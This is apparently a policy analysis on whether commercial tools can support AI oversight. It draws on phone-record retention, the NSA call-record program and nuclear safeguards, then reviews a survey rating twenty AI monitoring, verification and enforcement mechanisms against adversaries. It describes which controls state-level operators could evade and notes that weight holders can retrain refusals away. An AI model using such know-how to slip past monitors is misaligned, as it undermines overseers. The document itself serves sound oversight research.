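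The old rule has outlasted the kind of phone bill it was written for. The FCC set out to repeal 386 outdated rules and requirements in *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025), but this rule was not among them. The Code of Federal Regulations still listed it in January 2026, under *Preservation of Records of Communication Common Carriers*.

### Paying to keep phones tappable

New technology threatened a different kind of access, the wiretap. Police used to tap a phone by connecting equipment to the pair of wires that served it. By the early 1990s, with digital switches, mobile phones and call forwarding, a suspect's calls no longer had to pass along one pair of wires.

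Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). It requires phone companies to design their networks so that they can isolate one person's calls and give police the conversation and the numbers involved, when police have legal authority. CALEA covers calls as they happen, unlike the 18-month rule, which covers records of past calls.

Customers had no reason to pay for this, so Congress authorised $500 million to adapt older equipment. Phone companies generally had to cover the cost themselves for equipment they installed after January 1, 1995.

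Ten years later, officials wanted the same access to newer services. The Department of Justice (2004) took part in an FCC proceeding on applying CALEA to broadband. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* objected that Congress had deliberately written the law narrowly, and that the department was stretching it to cover internet calls and broadband providers. In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband and to internet phone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network.

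Access built for the police can also attract spies. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and copied some information that the police had requested under court orders.

### From a robbery to bulk surveillance

Two of the dissenting justices in Smith's case anticipated later arguments about both phone records and AI logs. Potter Stewart thought a list of the numbers someone had called could reveal the most intimate details of their life. Thurgood Marshall argued that people who give facts to a phone company for a limited business purpose shouldn't have to assume that others will get them for other purposes. He also rejected the idea that callers accept this risk voluntarily, since few people can manage without a phone, and he worried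 about journalists' sources and members of unpopular political groups.

The uses of telephone billing records did spread. A 1986 law let the FBI request toll billing records relevant to terrorism or spying investigations, according to a memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' call records in bulk in 2001 on the president's authority, and from 2006 it did so under court orders based on a business records law. It kept the records for five years, including those of people who weren't suspected of anything.

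When the program became public in 2013, the government defended it partly by arguing that collecting the records was a small imposition, because companies already kept them for at least 18 months "in the ordinary course of business" under the FCC's rule. emptywheel's *The White Paper's Selective Forgetting on FCC Phone Record Retention History* (2013) objects that the Justice Department had itself asked for the 18-month requirement, citing terrorism and espionage among its reasons.

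emptywheel, a blog on national security, adds that the department had a more open way to get older records. In early 2006 the FCC invited comments on the rule, but the department suggested looking into a longer period only in a footnote. If it had pressed for five years, the public could have argued openly about how long the government needed the records.

Courts and lawmakers later accepted part of the civil liberties objection. Congress began requiring a court order for pen registers in 1986 and ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's phone location records, even though the phone company holds them.

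### Why the NSA deleted its call records in 2018

Under the 2015 law, phone companies kept the records and the NSA needed court approval to request those connected with a particular target. It could get the numbers in contact with the target (the "first hop") and the numbers in contact with those (the "second hop").

On May 23, 2018, the NSA began deleting every call record it had obtained under this system since 2015. NSA (2018) said that its analysts had noticed irregularities in phone company data several months earlier, and that it had received some records it had no legal right to have. It couldn't separate these from the rest, so it decided to delete them all. EFF (2018), a digital rights group, put the number of records in the hundreds of millions and complained that the agency often blamed technical problems when it broke the law.

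The two hops help explain how a small fault can do so much damage. If a target has been in contact with 100 numbers, and each of those with 100 others, the request produces up to 10,000 second-hop numbers. If one of the first 100 is wrong, as many as 100 people with no connection to the target end up in the results, and nothing in their records marks them as mistakes.

Phone companies had built their systems for other purposes. PCLOB, the US government's privacy and civil liberties board, found that some violations happened because a phone company sent the wrong data in response to a proper NSA request. A company can usually correct a billing error when the customer complains, but people whose records wrongly reach an intelligence agency don't know to complain.

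The NSA announced in June 2018 that it had dealt with the root cause of the errors, but PCLOB found that they recurred over the life of the program despite considerable efforts to fix them. The program cost more than $100 million in three years, and the agency had stopped using it by the time the board reported. The FCC's $4,306 estimate was for keeping the records, while the NSA needed records accurate enough to satisfy a surveillance law.

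The comparison with AI has limits. A single phone record identifies two phone lines, so it can reveal a relationship even if nobody recorded the conversation. A token count reveals much less, so an investigator usually also needs the prompts, which providers tend to delete within weeks. Phone companies were also rarely the suspects, whereas an AI company may be keeping the records of its own conduct.

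### Why nuclear plants measure their material

Nuclear inspectors deal with that problem all the time, because the government that sends them the accounts is the one they are checking.

A plant that makes reactor fuel has its own reasons to keep track of its uranium and plutonium, because both are expensive, customers pay for exact amounts, and too much in one place can start a chain reaction. In its early years, the US Atomic Energy Commission relied heavily on the material's price to make private companies look after it, and charged them for what they lost.

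In 1965, NUMEC's plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, couldn't account for roughly 100 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs. The company paid for the losses, but investigators never established where all the uranium had gone. Payment didn't remove the risk that someone could use the missing uranium in a bomb, and the Atomic Energy Commission tightened its rules over the following years.

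The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks such accounts around the world. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to inspections, and the IAEA's model agreement of 1972 sets out how these work. Each country must run a national accounting system that collects measurements from its plants and reports to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with the plants' records and measure some of the material themselves.

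### A small material balance

"Material unaccounted for" is the difference between what should be in a plant according to its books and what people find when they measure it:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

The table gives a year's figures for an invented plant that makes plutonium fuel.

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, as measured | 100.0 |
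| Received during the year | + 300.0 |
| Shipped in finished fuel | − 298.0 |
| Removed in waste | − 2.0 |
| Stock according to the books | 100.0 |
| Closing stock, as measured | 98.5 |
| **Material unaccounted for** | **1.5** |

Small errors in scales and radiation detectors, along with plutonium stuck to pipes and equipment, may explain the missing 1.5 kg. The IAEA expects a plant of this kind to have a measurement uncertainty of about 0.5% of the material it handles, which is 1.5 kg for the 300 kg here. That is one standard deviation, so measurement errors alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one year out of three.

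The IAEA worries about 8 kg of plutonium because that is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. A gap of 8 kg at this plant would be more than five standard deviations, far too large for instrument error to explain.

### How inspectors check accounts they don't trust

A dishonest operator who took 8 kg of plutonium would make sure the books still balanced. Suppose the closing stock is in 100 cans of about 1 kg each, and the operator has replaced the plutonium in eight of them with something else. If inspectors choose 25 cans at random and measure the radiation from each, they have about a 91% chance of picking at least one of the eight fakes.

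The operator could instead take 80 g from every can. Each can would be only 8% short, so a rough measurement might miss it. Inspectors therefore also take a few small samples for precise analysis, some of which is done at the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna. Someone checking a data centre's declared jobs would likewise need to look for both a few invented jobs and a small exaggeration in every job.

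Measuring everything again at each visit would be slow, so inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. For traditional metal seals, the IAEA photographs random scratches inside the cap before use and compares the scratches with the photograph when an inspector brings the seal back. Newer seals record each opening electronically, and newer cameras digitally sign their pictures. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors can't assume that nothing happened while they were away, and may have to measure the contents again.

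Plants already have many instruments of their own, and the IAEA can save money by sharing them. But the operator then has access to equipment that produces evidence against it. Before relying on the results, the IAEA needs to authenticate them, which means establishing that they came from the right instrument and that nobody has altered them. It uses several methods:

- It takes its own copy of the signal as close to the sensor as possible, before the operator's computers process it.
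- The equipment signs the data with a key that the operator doesn't have.
- Inspectors seal the cabinets and protect the cables, so that tampering leaves traces.
- They test the instrument with reference material that they control.
- Independent specialists look for ways to defeat the equipment before the IAEA approves it.

The signature alone wouldn't be enough. An operator could put a sheet of lead between the plutonium and the detector, and the detector would sign a reading that was far too low. Tests and cameras help catch tricks like this.

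The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on verification, on top of what countries and plants spend on keeping their own nuclear accounts. Commercial measurement saves it a lot of work, but governments pay for most of what makes the measurements convincing to other governments. Governments also agree in advance on how inspectors may use the information, and the model agreement requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets. American phone customers had no comparable say when the uses of their records expanded.

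### What nuclear accounts can miss

At a large plant, even good measurements can miss a substantial theft. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel and measures it with an uncertainty of 1%, the standard deviation of its yearly balance is 80 kg. A theft of 8 kg would be a tenth of that, so the yearly balance would be almost useless for detecting it. Such plants therefore need more frequent balances, and more cameras and seals.

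In 2003 Japanese officials reported that a plant at Tokai had recovered about 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than calculations had predicted. They later attributed much of the gap to waste and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Nobody found evidence of theft, but 59 kg is more than seven times the amount the IAEA considers significant.

Accounts of declared material also can't reveal a secret plant. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked the declared material at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre while scientists worked on a secret weapons program at the same site. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and check it for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium that shouldn't be there.

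The comparison with AI works better for chips than for software. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count and seal, and a chip in one country can't also be in another. A model's weights are a file that someone can copy without removing anything from the original computer, so the developer's inventory would show nothing missing after a theft.

Unlike a can of plutonium, which inspectors can measure again a year later, a finished calculation normally leaves no lasting trace on the chip that ran it. An overseer who wants to check the work later needs a record made at the time.

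## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nuclear inspectors bring their own seals, cameras and detectors. In the other six cases, overseers mostly depend on equipment and records that a company created for itself or its customers. The table compares all seven.

| Case | What fact does it record? | How much does it cover? | Who could falsify it? | Who may read it? | Who can switch it off or delete it? | Who paid | What made it usable for oversight |
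|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fleet monitoring | A chip's identity, health and rough location | Enrolled chips, which rarely include smuggled ones | The operator, for readings the chip doesn't sign | The operator and NVIDIA; export officials during audits | The operator, though NVIDIA would notice | NVIDIA, which sells the chips | NVIDIA's sales condition |
| Confidential computing | Which software a machine has loaded | Attested machines, and little training | The chip maker, or someone with physical access | Users' apps, and auditors if the operator agrees | The operator | Cloud customers and companies selling private AI | A signature that the operator can't produce |
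| Content provenance | How someone made and edited a file | Very few images on news sites | The signer can lie, and anyone can strip the record | Anyone who has the file | The creator, or any platform that handles the file | Software, camera and AI companies | Laws that require AI companies to mark output |
| Customer records | Who used a model, when and how much, and sometimes the text | One provider's customers, but not its internal use | The provider; customers can lie about who they are | The provider, the customer and authorities with legal powers | The provider, and some customers for the text | Customers, through the price | The need to bill and to catch abuse |
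| Model documentation and audits | The developer's tests, limits and controls | What the developer or the law includes | The developer, mainly by leaving things out | The public, customers or regulators | The developer, within legal limits | Developers | Legal duties, and close access for a few evaluators |
| Telephone bills | Who called whom, when and for how long | Calls that cost extra, and fewer after flat-rate plans | The phone company, which rarely had a motive | The company, and agencies with legal authority | The company, after 18 months | Callers | A rule on how long to keep the records |
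| Nuclear accounts | How much uranium and plutonium a plant holds | Declared plants | The plant or its government | The national authority and the IAEA | The plant, though a broken seal would show | Plants, and governments for the inspections | Independent measurements, seals and cameras |

The table can't show how often commercial demand fails to produce a useful tool, because it includes only cases where somebody had already built one. Ansari's September 2026 survey is a useful check because it also covers mechanisms that no company sells.

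### Twenty ways to oversee AI in use

Ansari started with 27 proposed mechanisms and kept 20. Each had to differ from the others and have at least one academic source. Ansari also looked for each one in the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, as it stood on May 22, 2026. Ansari left out Microsoft's service because it largely resells OpenAI's models.

Ansari rated the mechanisms on a four-point scale, choosing the more cautious rating in case of doubt:

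- Currently deployable: a major provider already uses the underlying technology in production.
- Near-term: the technology exists, but companies need about two to three years to integrate it or scale it up.
- Requires R&D: important parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
- Speculative: the mechanism exists only as an idea.

| Job | Currently deployable | Not yet deployable |
|---|---|---|
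| Monitoring | Token counts; separate counts for reasoning and stored text; the region that served a request; customer identity and request tracing | Expert-activation logs (near-term); energy use per request (speculative) |
| Verification | Signed tool calls; reports of capability tests; records of the documents a model retrieved; readable reasoning | Attestation from a trusted execution environment (near-term); cryptographic proofs (R&D); a hardware-backed certificate for each answer (R&D) |
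| Enforcement | Access control; output filters; limits on where a model runs; rate limits; permission rules for agents; isolated workspaces for tools; an off-switch | None |

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms can be deployed now, including every enforcement mechanism. This isn't surprising, since providers need rate limits to share out scarce chips and access control to get paid.

An overseer may not be able to rely on a technology that is rated deployable. Ansari counts reports of capability tests as deployable, for example, but no provider signs the results in a way that would prove them genuine. A developer can leave out a bad result or test a different model.

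Ansari therefore also rated each mechanism against people trying to defeat it: users, operators, developers and people who retrain a model, each with low, medium or high resources. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari rated adequate.

| Who is cheating | Low resources | Medium resources | State-level resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Operator | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Someone who retrains the model | 1 | 2 | 1 |
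| Developer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are low partly because many of the mechanisms only start working after training. The operator row is more worrying because Ansari rated seventeen mechanisms inadequate against a state-level operator, including thirteen of the fifteen that are currently deployable. The other three (attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits) got a partial rating.

### Why a product can be ready and still fail

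Providers design most of these products to control their customers. A rate limit works because every request passes through the provider's servers, which count it. A government that runs a model on its own chips never sends those servers a request, so the limit doesn't affect it. Token counts, identity checks and off-switches fail for the same reason.

Someone who controls a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. A separate filter on the provider's servers would keep working after that, but only while the model runs there.

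Attestation and signed tool calls resist tampering better because they depend on a secret key. Anthropic and Google sign some of the reasoning their models produce between tool calls. If a customer alters it and sends it back, the provider can tell. To forge a signature, a government would have to steal the signing key or pressure whoever holds it.

Even the three partial ratings may be generous. The signatures let the provider check its own model's work, but don't yet give an outsider independent proof. Ansari credits rate limits because an operator would need a commercial platform to work at large scale, but that reasoning hardly applies to a government with its own data centres.

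Companies also have little financial reason to close the gap. Suppose fraud costs a provider $10 million a year, and a $2 million identity check would prevent 80% of it. The check would save $8 million, far more than it costs. For another $20 million, the provider could also catch foreign agents with expertly forged passports. But these agents pay their bills, so catching them would save the provider almost nothing.

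### How reliable the ratings are

Muhammad Babar Imtiaz, an engineer who had not previously worked on the survey, independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. Imtiaz agreed with Ansari on five. Imtiaz rated the other two, signed tool calls and readable reasoning, "near-term" instead of "currently deployable", partly because being able to see a model's reasoning is different from being able to trust it.

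The two raters agreed on 71.4% of the sample. Given how often each of them used each rating, chance would have produced about 38.8% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, is (71.4 − 38.8) / (100 − 38.8), or 0.53. Ansari's main figure is 0.74, from a version of kappa that treats one-step disagreements as less serious than larger ones. Ansari chose that version before comparing the ratings, but the sample is too small for either figure to be very informative. If the raters had also agreed on signed tool calls, the 0.74 would have been 0.87.

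Only Ansari rated the mechanisms against adversaries, so the finding about state-level operators is one person's judgement. Some of the ratings are also hard to explain, because a tool that can withstand a stronger opponent should also withstand a weaker one. Ansari rates token counts inadequate against an operator with low resources but partial against one with medium resources, and attestation likewise improves from partial to adequate.

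The evidence on what companies sell has limits too. Ansari searched the providers' documentation for keywords instead of reading it all, and Amazon's guide alone has about 4,800 pages. Ansari also dropped two proposals mainly because no provider sold them, but kept other unsold ones. Including the two dropped proposals would lower the deployable share from 75% to 68% (15 of 22).

A second rater might disagree about several mechanisms, but would still find the overall pattern that a provider's controls can't reach machines the provider doesn't run.

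### Three mechanisms that nobody sells

Customers can't buy energy readings for each request, expert-activation logs or cryptographic proofs from any of the four providers. The reasons differ.

The technology to measure energy use per request mostly exists, since data centres meter their electricity and GPUs report their own power draw. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Google has published a method for estimating the energy its Gemini models use, with a median of 0.24 watt-hours per text prompt. Ansari's "speculative" rating therefore looks too harsh, especially since, according to the survey, only a product decision keeps providers from offering the readings.

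Few other companies have published much. *TokWatt* (2026), which presents a database of energy figures, notes that OpenAI gave its average energy use per query without explaining its method, while the French company Mistral published a life-cycle analysis of one large model. Customers see token counts and response times but not power use, as *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) points out, so researchers have to estimate it.

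A provider would also have to decide how to divide the energy among requests, because one server handles many at once. Say a server draws 6 kilowatts for 10 seconds while answering 100 requests. It uses about 16.7 watt-hours, or 0.17 watt-hours per request if the provider divides it equally. If the provider divides it by tokens instead, a long request with 5% of the tokens gets 0.83 watt-hours. An overseer could compare providers' figures only if they all used the same rule.

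With such a rule, the readings could help inspectors find undeclared work. If a data centre answered a billion requests a day at an average of 0.24 watt-hours each, the requests would use 240 megawatt-hours a day, or a steady 10 megawatts. If the centre's electricity meter showed 14 megawatts, an inspector could ask about the other four. The inspector would need an average, not a median like Google's, because a few very long requests could use much of the energy.

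Energy figures mainly lack customer demand. Customers pay for tokens, so an energy figure doesn't help them check the bill. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) calls for verifiable figures and suggests that a one-to-five-star rating could help buyers compare services. The EU requires developers to document a model's energy consumption, but its form covers training, not individual requests.

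Many large models are "mixtures of experts". They contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. An expert-activation log records the router's choices, and might show whether a model is mostly writing code or answering factual questions, for example.

Developers already have a use for these logs. In reinforcement learning, a model often produces answers in one program and learns from them in another. Tiny numerical differences can make the two programs send the same token to different experts, which can destabilise training. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposed recording the first program's choices of experts and reusing them in the second. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls this the most important change for keeping reinforcement learning stable in a model of this type.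 *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, extends the method to entire multi-step sessions.

Producing the logs also takes little computing power. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, can return them with each answer and slows down by only about 2%, according to vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay*. Storing them is harder because they are much larger than the text. In vLLM's example, a 100-token prompt and a 50-token answer pass through 40 layers, each of which picks 22 experts per token. The resulting 132,000 choices take up 264 kilobytes at two bytes each, roughly 400 times the size of the text. But an overseer could probably manage with totals for each expert, which would need much less space.

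It is less clear what one could learn from the logs. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried in *RouteScan* to recognise harmful prompts without reading them, using the number of GPU threads working for each expert. On four open models, their detector had at least a 91% chance of scoring a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one, even for kinds of harm it hadn't seen.

A detector with that score could still be wrong about most of the prompts it flags. It might catch 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly flag 15% of harmless ones. If 1,000 out of a million prompts were harmful, it would catch 800 and flag about 150,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 190 would be correct. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) found only modest differences in which experts the two kinds of prompt used, but it compared just ten prompts per group.

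Lv and colleagues also assume that the provider cooperates and reports its readings honestly. The logs carry a privacy risk too. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) describes how someone can use them to tell whether a particular text was in the private data used to adapt a model. So the technology exists and the cost is modest, but no customer is asking for the logs and some would have reason to object.

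Cryptographic proofs known as zero-knowledge proofs can show which model produced an answer when the model is small, but Ansari considers them far too slow for the largest models. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the answer, proving a two-second answer would take more than half an hour on the same machine. A provider that proved only one answer in 1,000 would still double its computing costs.

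Cost is therefore the main obstacle, and customers are less likely to pay to reduce it because confidential computing is cheaper and offers similar evidence with very little slowdown. A treaty inspector might still prefer the proofs, because they don't depend on keys held by American chip makers. Ansari's "inadequate" rating for the proofs reflects the lack of a product more than a weakness in the mathematics.

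### Conditions that might make a commercial tool useful

For commercial infrastructure to be useful for oversight, it may be enough that buyers and overseers need the same kind of proof, even if they need to know different facts. In nuclear accounting the fact is the same, since a plant that sells fuel by weight and its inspector both need to know how much uranium the plant has. But users of private AI want to know that nobody reads their messages, while a regulator may want to know that a chatbot screens for signs of self-harm. An attestation can help with both.

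It also seems to help if the buyer and the overseer distrust the same party. People who didn't trust Meta with their messages gave it a reason to fix faults that would also have misled an auditor. Telephone bills are an exception, because callers wanted to check the phone company's charges, while the police suspected the callers. The records were still good evidence, because the company had nothing to gain by protecting a suspect.

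Tools may spread faster if few suppliers control them. NVIDIA could announce a tracking requirement for cloud companies in many countries because those companies had few good alternatives to its chips. Ansari's comparison of four settings also supports this. Cloud platforms could use ten of the twenty mechanisms as main levers, compared with seven for a national regulator, five for a treaty and one for companies regulating themselves. But concentration doesn't guarantee that a tool will spread to overseers. Only a handful of companies develop the largest models, and no overseer gets their expert-activation logs. Concentration can also make a foreign government reluctant to rely on a tool, as with attestation, where American companies hold the keys.

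Defaults matter because most people don't change them. Token counts cover every paid request because customers can't turn them off, whereas Amazon's full request logs are off until a customer enables them. ChatGPT attaches a provenance record to its pictures by default, but the record is only useful if the companies that handle the pictures later, such as social media platforms, preserve it.

In five of the seven cases, a law, treaty or sales condition made people keep or share records. Confidential computing developed without such a requirement. Requirements also don't always work. Several AI companies had no public detector when California began requiring one, and the American rule on telephone records lost much of its force when phone companies stopped charging by the call.

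Seven cases are too few to separate these conditions, which often occur together. NVIDIA's requirement, for instance, is compulsory because customers have few other suppliers. Since all seven cases involve existing tools, they are better evidence that a condition isn't necessary than that it is sufficient.

### Should governments rely on commercial demand?

Gloria Z favours encouraging the market for verifiable private AI but also provides much of the evidence for caution, so the two sides here are opposing arguments more than opposing groups of people.

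Governments could steer demand through what they buy. For example, a health ministry that buys a chatbot could require attestation in the contract, and other customers would then probably get the feature too. Ansari thinks the cheapest improvement would be for providers to offer attestation through their ordinary model services, since much of the hardware already supports it.

Standards would help because companies offer different products under the same name. Amazon charges for an output filter that customers can adjust, while Anthropic applies its own rules on its servers. OpenAI offers a free tool that customers have to call separately, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four kinds of harm. A law that required "output filtering" without defining it would mean something different at each company.

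Public money could fund features that customers don't want enough to pay for. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, and joint investment by governments and AI companies ranked sixth, partly because it could pay for protection that no company could justify alone. But the experts were thinking mainly about attacks and theft, so the ranking supports the case for better security more directly than the case for oversight.

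The main attraction of this strategy is speed. In the April 2026 hardware survey, Ansari describes a proposal to put 10,000 small metering circuits on each AI chip. Together they would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, overseers would have to wait until between mid-2032 and early 2035.

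The first objection is that a valid attestation can falsely reassure a regulator, who may then stop looking for a second virtual machine running beside the attested one. Gloria Z expects attackers to exploit this kind of complacency, for example where staff no longer revoke stolen keys or where software accepts a signature without checking it.

An overseer would also depend on companies whose plans can change. Ansari's evidence for reports of capability tests includes OpenAI's Evals platform, but OpenAI planned to shut it down on November 30, 2026, less than three months after Ansari's survey appeared. The risk is greater with hardware, because a country that could remotely disable chips around the world would gain political leverage that many other governments would reject.

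Early designs can also be hard to replace. Some attestation hardware has its cryptography built in, so if researchers break the method, owners have to replace the chips. A weak standard could therefore remain in use for years.

Critics also worry about surveillance. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to intercepting communications than to checking a company's accounts. Lv and colleagues couldn't reliably recover whole prompts from GPU readings that included no text, but the readings still contained some information about what users had written.

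Supporters have a good answer to the worry about inflexible designs, which is to keep the parts likely to change out of the hardware. Banks have reported suspicious payments for decades, while regulators adjusted the amounts and warning signs that trigger a report. An AI regulator could likewise update the list of approved programs without replacing a chip. Supporters can reply to the worry about surveillance that attestation means auditors don't have to read conversations, and that the alternative might be an ordinary service whose staff can read everything.

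Critics can reply that a cheap tool may weaken the political pressure for a better one. Congress, for example, settled for a warning when phone companies shorten the time they keep call records. Privacy rules can also change after people come to depend on a system. An attestation can show that a program follows its rules about whom to report, but it can't stop a government from demanding broader rules.

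The best choice probably depends on whom the overseer is worried about. A national regulator could start with commercial tools, while a treaty inspector would need independent checks from the outset.

In either case, someone should be paid to try to defeat the tools before an overseer relies on them. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' paper ranked specifications for this kind of high-level security testing second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendations.
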